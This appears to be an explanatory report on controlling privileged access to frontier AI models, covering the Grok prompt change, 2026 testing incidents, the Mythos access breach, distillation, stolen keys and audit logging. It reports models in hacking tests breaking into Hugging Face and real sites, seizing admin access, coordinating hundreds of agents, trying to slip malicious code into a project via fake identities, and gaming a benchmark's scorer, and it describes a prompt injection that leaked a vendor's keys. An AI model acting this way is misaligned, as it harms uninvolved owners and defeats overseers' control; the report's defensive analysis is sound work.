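A system prompt is easy to change and simple controls can protect it, but a mistake in it reaches the public immediately. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when answering questions about other subjects, such as business software. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that the change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that it was unauthorised and had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. xAI didn't say who made the change or how they bypassed the review.

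In an earlier incident, in February, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, told users an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The company reversed the change.

xAI had a review process in May, but the system that served Grok apparently accepted a prompt that hadn't been through it. A stronger design makes approval a technical condition. For every change x, the serving system would check that

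proposer(x) ≠ approver(x)

and reject the change otherwise. Engineers could still approve each other's work, so the rule wouldn't require a separate department. To get around it, someone would need a colleague's help or control of the serving system itself.

After the May incident, xAI promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also began publishing its prompts and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. These two measures help people notice a bad change but can't prevent one.

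A two-person rule can delay an urgent repair at night. The company can avoid this by letting one person restore the last approved prompt, while still requiring two people to approve any new text. The same exception would work for filters if it only allowed one person to restore a stricter setting.

### What happened when testers reduced the safeguards

In the summer of 2026, three organisations found that models they were testing with the hacking filters off had acted against real people or systems.

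OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that require a model to exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company tested an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters, system prompts and automatic review of risky actions that it uses in its products. The models could run code and install software through an internal service, but weren't allowed to use the internet. Until early July, many research workloads shared one credential for that service. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they weren't running on these tests.

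Between 11 and 13 July, the models broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 700 agents took part. One team's permission to run a test can therefore be used by hundreds of agents. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

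OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and cases of internet access that the rules didn't allow. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads and let the tests resume on 7 July. It didn't connect its models to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

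For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning in all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also defining who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. High-risk workloads must run in isolated virtual machines with no direct or indirect internet access.

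According to OpenAI, its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It would probably do less well in the next incident, because OpenAI improved the monitors using lessons from this one. The alert of 27 June also shows that detection isn't enough if nobody has to act on it. The 30-minute rule addresses that failure by making doubt lead to a pause.

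Withdrawing the models also took time, partly because a company can only revoke access to copies it knows about. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with this family of research models and locked the weights. On 29 July, it shut down one more version it had since found.

OpenAI (2026) also disclosed incidents at two outside testing partners. One partner, the security company Irregular, had meant to isolate its tests from the internet and had told the models that they were offline, but a configuration mistake left the models connected. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real site. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July, paused the tests and added safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how it assesses partners' requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects of partners on isolation,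 credentials, monitoring and when to stop.

The other partner was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in simulated networks. The companies' hacking filters were off. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

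All of Sol's actions came from one run, so Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. That rate isn't a reliable estimate for other settings, because some agents found and used what earlier agents had left online.

The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff then stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI acknowledges that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It hadn't told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and nobody was watching the runs live. AISI is now adding live monitoring and finer network controls, and staff will have to justify internet access for each test.

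Axios reported that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, said their models had broken into real systems during testing before release.

### Limits that come with the permission

Dita's permission p4 doesn't limit what the helpful-only model can reach while it works. The incidents suggest that permission to run a model without safeguards should carry its own limits on network, tools and time. For a hacking test, Dita's grant might look like this:

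| Part of the grant | Setting |
|---|---|
| Model | one named version |
| Safeguards turned off | filters on hacking requests |
| Safeguards left on | monitoring, and review of risky actions |
| Network | the simulated targets and a read-only store of approved software |
| Tools | code execution, with credentials that work only for this run |
| Time | eight hours, renewable after somebody has read the record |
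| Stopping and restarting | any on-call responder may stop the run, and somebody outside the team must approve a restart |

The grant separates two kinds of safeguard that OpenAI had turned off together. Filters stop a model from helping with hacking at all, so they would spoil the test. System prompts and reviews of risky actions help keep an agent within its task. After the incident, OpenAI found that running its models with the software and system prompt from its products could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the test more than a hundredfold. The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI didn't report whether the models also solved fewer tasks. If they solved about as many, there would be little reason to test without those protections.

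The network limit would have helped most at AISI. The agents needed to download tools, but they didn't need to open accounts or message strangers. A store of approved software would have given them the tools without letting them contact anyone. Blocking a few websites would have been less effective, because a site that offers downloads can also host discussions with its users.

Irregular already intended to limit network access, so writing that limit into the grant would have changed nothing unless someone also checked that it worked. Before each run, the environment could try to contact a harmless outside address that the company controls, and the run would start only if the attempt failed. This would catch an open connection before the model could use it.

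OpenAI's case is the hardest for the proposal because the company restricted the network and the restriction failed. Adding barriers helps only if they don't share a weakness. Two independent barriers that each fail in 1% of tests would both fail in 0.01%. If they depend on the same internal service, one flaw in it could defeat both, and they could fail together in close to 1% of tests. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3 and four at SL4. OpenAI has decided to put separate network controls around the test environment and around the cluster that runs it.

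A time limit would probably have helped at OpenAI too. Agents were more likely to join in the unauthorised activity the longer they were allowed to work, and hard tasks made this worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Pausing an agent for review after hours without progress would have interrupted many of these runs.

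### Do the limits spoil the test?

Real attackers have the internet, can choose their tools and may work for weeks. A model that fails in a sealed environment might succeed with a search engine and another day. The company could then underestimate the model and release it with weak safeguards, so overly tight limits on testing are also a safety risk. AISI allowed internet access for this reason, and OpenAI likewise gave some agents far more room to reason than its products do.

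The argument is strongest against a fixed time limit. A renewable limit avoids most of the problem, because a promising run can continue as long as somebody keeps checking what the agent has done. Where network access is restricted, testers can provide stored copies of web pages and software, although these can't include everything an attacker might look up. AISI was already using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it aims to add them to its simulated networks while keeping the realism it needs.

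Open access can also make a test score a poor measure of the skill being tested. ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether a model can find and exploit a flaw, but agents with internet access looked for ways to get the answers without doing so. METR and Redwood found that, within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had a method for producing the answer to any task. The agents then spent most of their effort trying to get the scoring program to accept the answers as legitimately obtained.

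The break-in at Hugging Face revealed abilities that the benchmark might never have shown, such as coordinating hundreds of agents against a working company. Testers have good reason to measure those abilities, but they can do it on a realistic company network they build themselves, with staff playing the employees. If a test needs the live internet, a second person from outside the team should approve it, and someone with the power to stop it should watch. Even then, the company can only permit its testers to attack systems whose owners have agreed, and neither Hugging Face nor the maintainer in AISI's test had agreed.

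## How do outsiders get in without permission?

A company can assign every role correctly and still serve the wrong person. In the four-person example, only Boris should have p2, the relaxed hacking filter. If Ana steals his key, borrows his account or passes the vetting under a false name, the service gives her the setting meant for a security professional, even though UA and PA are both correct. The known cases have five main causes, and many involve more than one: over-trusted vendors, false identities, stolen credentials, shared accounts and access that nobody withdrew.

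### The Mythos breach

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited it to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one person who asked not to be named. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported that person's account.

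Anthropic confirmed much less. A spokesperson said the company was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access" through a vendor's environment, according to AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had no evidence that the access affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment. Anthropic didn't explain in these statements how the group got in.

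Bloomberg's source explained how a group used Anthropic's Mythos model without permission, in a passage that Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces. The source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models, which a data breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, had revealed. To avoid notice, the members built simple websites and asked no hacking questions. They reportedly reached other unreleased models too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, wrote on 23 April that they reportedly still had access.

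If this account is right, the contractor's role may have included Mythos and one worker let friends use it, or the role may have covered only other models and the service failed to check the model name against it. The guessing suggests the second explanation, because people seldom have to guess the address of something they are allowed to use. The published accounts don't settle which happened. Stricter rules for the contractor's staff would address the first fault, and checking the model name on every request would address the second.

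In either case, Anthropic's security depended on the vendor's. Suppose an evaluation firm receives one key that 40 employees can read. UA then has one entry for the firm, but all 40 can send requests to the unreleased version, as can anyone who breaks into one of their laptops. David Lindner, a security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought that thousands of people at Anthropic's partner companies probably had access to Mythos, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. With 3,000 users and a yearly risk of one in 1,000 for each, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 95%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but the success of one online group is weak evidence for that.

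The model developer can give each of the vendor's workers a separate account and limit it to the models under test. Anthropic applies part of this idea to vetted users. In the Red Team and Specialized tiers of its programme, an organisation may add only people from the team named in its application. If a company relies on outside testers, its approval doesn't cover them, and Anthropic tells the testing firm to submit its own application. Separate accounts also let the model developer cut off one worker without stopping the vendor's legitimate evaluations. They don't prevent a worker with genuine permission from letting others in, which reportedly happened here.

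Criminals have targeted vendors. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking actor who planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated evaluation environment, which then disclosed the vendor's keys for several AI companies' services. The actor then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The stated goal was access to a pre-release Claude model, but more than a dozen attempts to reach one failed. The evaluation environment was a confused deputy, because it used its access to the keys on a stranger's behalf. A vendor can keep the keys outside such an environment and have a separate program add them to outgoing requests. A hijacked agent could still send requests through that program, but it couldn't copy the keys and pass them on.

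The same report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases, a campaign to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This is consistent with the forum group's claim that it did no harm, but the report can't confirm the claim because it covers only a selection of notable cases.

### False identities

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around this restriction and collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic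 to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through network addresses and request metadata, and that other companies corroborated some of its findings, but it did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the three companies and used the disclosure to argue for chip export controls, so its attributions deserve more scrutiny than a neutral investigator's would.

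The accounts needed only an ordinary customer's permissions. The average account sent only about 700 requests, which a busy application can exceed in an hour, so a limit on each account would have done little. Much of the access came through proxy services, which resell Claude to people who can't buy it directly. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

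Stricter identity checks make false accounts harder to create. Anthropic tightened its checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. Honest students and researchers use the same routes, so the checks also make access harder for them.

Identity checks can also fail. Anthropic found that the actor who wanted the pre-release model had automated parts of identity verification to open accounts at exchanges and marketplaces. The actor also sent victims to a fake verification page that relayed a real check. Victims completed the check honestly, and the actor took over their verified sessions. The check confirmed that a real person was present, but not who controlled the account afterwards. A programme that relies on photo ID and a selfie has the same weakness.

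A company can also make false accounts less useful. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data collected by people trying to copy its models by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) links the drop to restrictions on Claude's reasoning. These restrictions work even when Anthropic doesn't know who owns an account.

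The remaining 1 to 10% could still be useful to a competitor. One percent of 16 million exchanges is 160,000, about the size of DeepSeek's whole campaign, although the October figures measure reasoning text rather than exchanges. Copiers also adapt, and one company had earlier tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting reasoning, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Between its February and September reports, Anthropic disrupted further copying attacks by seven Chinese AI companies. A company that withholds reasoning from ordinary accounts also withholds it from outside evaluators who work without an agreement, so it needs another way to give those evaluators access.

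False identities are more dangerous in a vetted role than in an ordinary one. In one case in the September report, a researcher in a region where Claude isn't available used American servers to hide their location while working on a dangerous influenza virus. The false location got the researcher an account but didn't remove the biology filters on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Someone who fooled the reviewers of a biology programme would have faced fewer filters.

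### Stolen keys

A criminal can use a real customer's stolen key instead of inventing a customer. Anthropic notes that the thief can resell the key, that the owner pays for the requests, and that the activity appears under the owner's name. One stolen key was used in attacks on other organisations for roughly three weeks. A political hacker ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys, switching among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' traffic. In all the thefts Anthropic's report describes, the keys came from customers' systems, not the company's own.

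Customers often publish keys by accident, in code, websites or phone apps. One criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys. Other thieves trick customers into installing malicious software. One group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

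In January 2025 Microsoft disclosed a lawsuit against ten people whom it accused of using stolen customer keys to enter its Azure OpenAI Service, bypassing the safeguards and selling the access. A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. In February it named four of the defendants, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. A lawsuit can disrupt a business that needs a website and regular customers, but it does little to stop other people from using keys they find in public code.

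Expiry limits how long a thief can use a key. If a key lasts seven days and is stolen at a random moment, it works for another three and a half days on average, and never for more than seven. The stolen key that worked for three weeks would have stopped working within the first week. An access token that lasts an hour would give the thief 30 minutes on average. Creating a new key each week helps only if the customer also cancels the old one.

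Seven days is still a long time for an attacker with AI agents. In one of the September cases, criminals used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Short lifetimes also fail when malicious software stays on the victim's computer. The fake resellers' software kept monitoring for new sessions after the victim had reset the old ones, so the software also had to be removed from the computer.

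### Shared accounts

Account sharing is harder to prevent than theft because the account holder usually shares willingly. Anthropic found one account that a reseller had opened with a randomly generated email address. More than a dozen unrelated customers sent tens of thousands of messages through it in a few days, and one of them spent about an hour using it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. A company reviewing such an account sees several people's work mixed together, and it learns nothing about the other users by checking the registered owner.

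Honest firms also share accounts, often to save money. If ten testers share one login and one of them leaves, the firm must either change the password, which interrupts the other nine, or let the former employee keep access. If each tester had a separate account, the firm could close the former employee's account without affecting the others.

The defence is a named account for each person, with a login tied to a device they carry. This stops people from sharing a password, but Boris could still log in himself and type other people's questions. The limits of 75 and 25 users in Anthropic's higher tiers have the same gap, because they apply to accounts rather than to the people behind them. Contracts help a little, because under Anthropic's terms a firm that serves customers without approval, for example by reselling its access, can be removed from the programme.

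### Access that nobody withdrew

When Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, it defined a clear role, approved researcher, and used an application process to decide who held it. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta could refuse new applicants, but it couldn't take the copies back. The role gave researchers more access than most of their experiments needed, since they could have run the model without having a copy of the weights. If Meta had provided access through an interface instead, it could have closed accounts, but it would also have blocked some legitimate research, such as work on the weights themselves.

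A company that keeps the weights can withdraw access, but somebody has to do it. People ask for access when a project starts but have little reason to report that they no longer need it. Setting an end date means the company doesn't have to rely on those reports. If Chen's evaluation lasts 20 business days, the role can end on the last of them unless a named employee renews it. Forgetting to renew it makes Chen wait an afternoon, whereas forgetting to remove a role with no end date leaves an unused account open to thieves for years.

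Ending a person's role may not end all the access that came with it, so the company also has to cancel their keys, close their open sessions and stop any agents that are still running. Expiry doesn't remove anything the person has already copied. It is also less effective when people renew roles out of habit, so whoever renews a role should have to name the work that remains.

### What vetted programmes require of accounts

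Anthropic and OpenAI now both require users to meet account-security conditions in exchange for fewer restrictions. The most common condition is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. If that proof is a code, a fake website can collect it and pass it on to the real one. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a hardware security key, prevent this. The key signs a challenge that includes the website's address, so a signature made for the fake site doesn't work on the real one.

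Since 1 September 2026, OpenAI has required hardware security keys for all individual accounts in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. OpenAI's announcement sets no such rule for organisations, although it lists account security among the controls on Daybreak access. Organisations can get the more permissive Red tier, so their accounts are at least as attractive to thieves as individual ones.

Anthropic sets its conditions by tier. In early December 2026 they were:

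| Condition | Defense, until 15 December | Defense, from 15 December | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | any kind | phishing-resistant | phishing-resistant | phishing-resistant |
| API keys in the Claude Console | must expire within seven days | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed |
| Company email domain, company-controlled devices, outbound network controls and background checks | no | no | yes | yes |
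| Single sign-on, and managed devices with malware protection | no | no | no | yes |

The instructions for API keys aren't quite consistent. Red Team and Specialized applicants must attest that they replace their keys at least every seven days, but the setup steps for the Claude Console, the website where API customers manage their work, require keys to be turned off in both tiers. The stricter rule applies there, because a workspace stays inactive until it meets the requirements. Anthropic recommends moving to workload identity federation, which replaces long-lived keys with temporary tokens.

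The Console can check some of these conditions, such as whether a workspace allows keys. For others, such as background checks, Anthropic relies on what the organisation reports. A careless firm could report controls that it applies badly, and Anthropic might find out only after an incident.

Turning off keys and requiring phishing-resistant login should stop most of the thefts described above, because a key copied from public code would no longer give access to a vetted workspace. Neither measure stops software that steals a session after the user has logged in. Malware protection helps against such software, but Anthropic requires it only in the Specialized tier. Individual researchers in the Defense tier may work on their own laptops, where a false offer of cheap access could do the most damage.

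These conditions also affect who can do legitimate testing. A hardware key is a small burden for Boris. Without API keys, he would need an identity provider to run his own programs, and that is easier for a firm with technical staff to arrange than for someone working alone. Requiring company-controlled devices and background checks makes sense for a team that writes exploits, but it would exclude many independent researchers from the Defense tier.

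Contractors who evaluate unreleased models work under separate agreements whose security terms are seldom public. The Mythos group reportedly entered through such a contractor. An evaluator with an unreleased or helpful-only model can do at least as much harm as a vetted user, so the model developer should make the login and key rules for evaluators at least as strict as those for vetted users. The developer could lend hardware keys and prepared laptops to small evaluation firms that can't afford their own.

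## What should be logged, and what can an audit show?

People use the word "audit" for three different things:

- An access log records each use of a permission. It answers who did what, with which model, when and on whose approval.
- An access review is a periodic check of who holds which role. It answers who could do something today, and whether they still need to.
- An independent audit is an examination of the company by outsiders. It answers whether the company does what it claims to do.

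Suppose Dita, the internal tester, moves to the marketing department in March and nobody removes her tester role. She never uses it again, so the access log contains nothing unusual. An access review would find the pair (Dita, tester) in UA, the list of who holds which role, and her new manager would have no reason to let her keep the role. If the company has stopped doing access reviews, nobody may notice the role until an independent auditor checks the list.

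### What a log entry should contain

For ordinary computer systems, TAMU-CC's *AU-3 Content of Audit Events*, a university security rule, suggests recording the time, the addresses involved, the user or process, the outcome and the access rule that the system applied. Logs for a language model should also record the model version and safeguard settings, because the same request can get different answers when either changes. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds the human decisions behind those settings, such as approvals and temporary exceptions. In its example, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and months later the bank has to find out which version was live, what its prompt was and who approved it. In many companies, that information is scattered across configuration files and emails.

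An entry for one request from Boris, the vetted security professional, might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Request and time | number 88,121, 3 November 2026, 14:02:11 UTC |
| Caller | Boris's account, logged in with his hardware key |
| Program acting for the caller | scanning agent, started by Boris at 13:40 |
| Active role | vetted, expires 1 December |
| Model version | exact version, not just the product name |
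| Safeguard settings | hacking filter relaxed, all others standard |
| Tools used | code execution, with the address of the target |
| Approval relied on | number 417, for tests of one client's server |
| Outcome | answered |
| Content | fingerprints of the request and the answer, with the text stored elsewhere for 30 days |

The fingerprints are cryptographic hashes, which let many people work with the log without reading Boris's requests. Anyone who sees a plain hash of a short request can easily guess the request by hashing likely sentences and comparing the results, so the service should mix in a secret value before hashing.

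The log should also record refused requests. Otherwise, nobody will see that a caller failed, say, 99 times before succeeding. A separate program can use the company's records to check whether the permission used for each answered request belonged to the caller's active role. A mismatch means the service failed to enforce its own rules, for example by serving an unreleased model to someone who had guessed its name.

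### Reconstructing a disputed request

On 20 November a hospital reports that somebody broke into its server on 3 November, and sends the model developer a copy of the exploit. The investigator hashes the file and searches the log for that hash. It will match only if the attacker saved the model's answer unchanged, so the investigator also searches for requests whose tools contacted the hospital's address. Both searches lead to request 88,121.

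Boris says he never asked for the exploit. The login entry shows that his session began with his own hardware key, so it's unlikely that someone else logged in with a stolen password. The agent's entries show that it read a web page at 13:58 and sent the request four minutes later. Approval 417 covers a different server, so the request was outside Boris's permission, whoever thought of it. The tool entry shows that the agent both wrote and ran the exploit. Because 30 days haven't passed, the investigator can still check the stored text of the web page for hidden instructions.

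If the page contains such instructions, Boris was probably careless rather than malicious. But Ojewale and colleagues point out that an audit trail shows the order of events, not what caused them, so the investigator still has to interview Boris.

A reliable log also protects people from false accusations. *AUDITA* (2026) traces this idea to PeerReview, an earlier system in which computers signed all their messages and recorded them in tamper-evident logs, so a computer that had followed the rules could always prove it. If Boris's program signed each request with a private key, nobody at the model developer could forge a request from him, although someone who stole the key still could.

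Structured fields make such searches much faster. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) planted a hidden-instruction attack in simulated agent logs. A text search for the safety check on the harmful action returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only that entry. They designed the attack and the searches themselves, and compared their system with plain text logs rather than a commercial product, so an ordinary company would probably gain less.

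### Keeping the log out of the hands of the people in it

An engineer who relaxes a filter without permission has a reason to delete the log entry. NIST warns that privileged users may switch off logging or change the records about themselves, in guidance reproduced in Truyo's *Audit Management*. Under NIST's rule, as given in CSF Tools' *Protection of Audit Information*, only a subset of privileged users may manage the logs. For systems that need more protection, NIST's options include storage that nobody can overwrite and a physically separate machine, according to Open Security Architecture.

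A hash chain makes changes visible. If e_i is entry number i, H computes a fingerprint and ∥ means joining two pieces of data, then each entry gets the value

c_i = H(e_i ∥ c_{i−1})

If somebody changes entry 500 in a log of 1,000, its fingerprint no longer matches. Correcting that fingerprint breaks the match at entry 501, and so on to the end of the log. To hide the change, the person has to recompute 501 fingerprints, which a computer can do almost instantly. A chain therefore provides little protection against an administrator who controls the whole log, unless somebody else holds a copy of a later fingerprint.

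Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this on simulated logs of 10,000 events, editing or deleting entries at ten positions. The chain alone revealed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, because no later entry could expose it. Sealing the entries in batches of 100, each with its own fingerprint, made that change detectable too. Neither method detected a fork, in which the operator keeps two complete and consistent histories and shows a different one to each inspector. Publishing the batch fingerprints on a public blockchain exposed all ten forks.

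Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits, and recommend a public blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral record keeper. They didn't test simpler alternatives, such as a timestamping service. The overhead is small in any case. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, so a day's log of a million requests would take up about half a gigabyte. Publishing that day's fingerprints on a cheap blockchain would cost about $23.

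None of these methods shows that the log is complete or accurate. A request that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry, and an attacker who takes over the machine can write false ones. The service can reduce the risk of missing entries by withholding each answer until it has logged the request. A logging fault then stops the service, which may be acceptable for the helpful-only model but not for a public chatbot. An auditor can also look for missing entries by comparing the number of log entries with the number of requests the billing system counted.

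### How many alarms can people check?

A log of a million requests a day is too long to read, so a company uses an automated detector to choose what people look at. Suppose 10 of the million requests are harmful, and the detector catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it flags 9.5 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

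9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If each flag takes ten minutes to check, the company needs about 21 people working eight hours a day, and more than 99% of what they read will be harmless.

If 20,000 requests a day come from privileged roles, such as vetted users and testers, and the rate of harm is the same, there is one harmful request every five days. The detector wrongly flags about 20 requests a day. Its precision is still 0.9%, because precision depends on the rate of harm and the detector's error rates, not on the number of requests. But one person can check 20 flags in under three and a half hours, so a company can have people review every flag on privileged accounts, where a harmful request is also more likely to get a dangerous answer.

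The detector's error rates on public traffic may not hold for privileged traffic. Boris's ordinary work looks like an attack, so a detector tuned on public traffic might wrongly flag 5% of requests like his. That would again produce 1,000 false alarms a day, from only 20,000 requests. The company should measure the detector's error rates separately on privileged traffic and adjust it for that traffic.

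Counting flags by account helps on the public service. Suppose the million requests come from 100,000 accounts that send ten each, and all ten harmful requests come from one account. If false alarms are independent, the chance that an innocent account gets three or more flags in a day is about 1 in 8 million. A rule that sends a reviewer only accounts with at least three flags would catch the attacker almost every time and send it an innocent one about once every 80 days. Real false alarms aren't independent, because a security student will trigger many of them. An attacker can also evade the rule by spreading the ten requests over ten accounts, unless the company can connect the accounts.

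An alarm is useful only if someone is required to act on it. OpenAI's staff received an alarm two weeks before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they let the test continue.

### Retention and privacy

A company can count flags by account without storing anyone's text, but model developers argue that some attacks can be detected only by comparing the requests themselves. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who keeps rewording the same prompt, hundreds of times if necessary, until one version gets through. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept requests and answers for 30 days on its Mythos-class models, which include the public Fable 5 series. The change affected only organisations that had arranged zero data retention, which had to allow storage to use those models.

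Anthropic's staff can't normally read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers may read it through a controlled route, for example after an automated flag, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't change. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless it was flagged or the law requires the company to keep it.

Anthropic expected objections to its data-logging requirement because many customers have promised their own clients confidentiality. In a risk report quoted by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), it called the policy a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI then offered an alternative, described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The text stays on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that only the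 customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across requests and send OpenAI the type and severity of a problem, but not the text. A customer who disputes a decision can choose to share the text.

Anthropic has since announced a similar option in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems check the records for misuse and stolen credentials, and the customer's own staff review anything flagged. Anthropic planned to introduce this in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, according to *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal business applications.

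The programmes for vetted users have their own rules:

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Default | retention required | approval doesn't include zero data retention |
| Exceptions | organisations already exempt on Fable or Mythos models, for internal use | customers can arrange zero data retention separately |
| Strongest conditions | retention always required for products that customers use | for GPT-6 Cyber, zero data retention only with OpenAI's new monitoring system |

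OpenAI had already warned in April that its more permissive cyber models might face limits where it had less visibility, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted defenders*.

Amazon's Bedrock service still lacks the human review that Anthropic's programme normally requires, so for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers who are exempt from retention. An ordinary security firm can't use the programme there, even if it is willing to let Anthropic keep its requests.

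Storing records with the customer works well when the customer is the victim. A bank wants to know if somebody has stolen an employee's key, and its staff can quickly tell whether a flagged request was genuine. But if the customer is a dishonest firm, the employees who review the flags have every reason to dismiss them. Sending the provider a flag without the text of the request doesn't help much either, because "exploit development, high severity" could describe an authorised test or a crime.

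A partial solution is to let the model developer ask to see individual requests. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so a customer can reveal three events out of a thousand and keep the rest secret. The developer can use the fingerprints in the log to check that the customer hasn't altered the text. A vetted firm could agree, as a condition of access, to reveal a flagged request within a day and show the written consent of the target's owner. This depends on the firm's cooperation, but a refusal would be a reason to suspend the account.

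### Test questions in the developer's logs

Chen, the outside evaluator, has a different reason to worry about logs. Logs of Chen's requests contain the test questions, and the company could train its next model on them. Suppose a model can solve 40% of a set of questions, and the company trains it on the answers to half of them. It might then solve all of those and 40% of the rest, for a score of 70%. Chen would mistake the higher score for a large improvement in skill.

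Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe this as one half of a two-sided problem. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_M what it needs from the evaluator, and define P_E and R_E in the same way for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when

P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

Chen needs to know how the safeguards work, but the company wants to hide this from attackers. The company needs to check that Chen is keeping to the agreed tests, which is easiest to do by reading Chen's questions. Bucknall and colleagues argue that most proposals for secure testing protect only the company. Evaluators usually work through an interface that the company runs, and have to trust its promise not to store their requests. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic method that could prove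 an interface wasn't logging requests.

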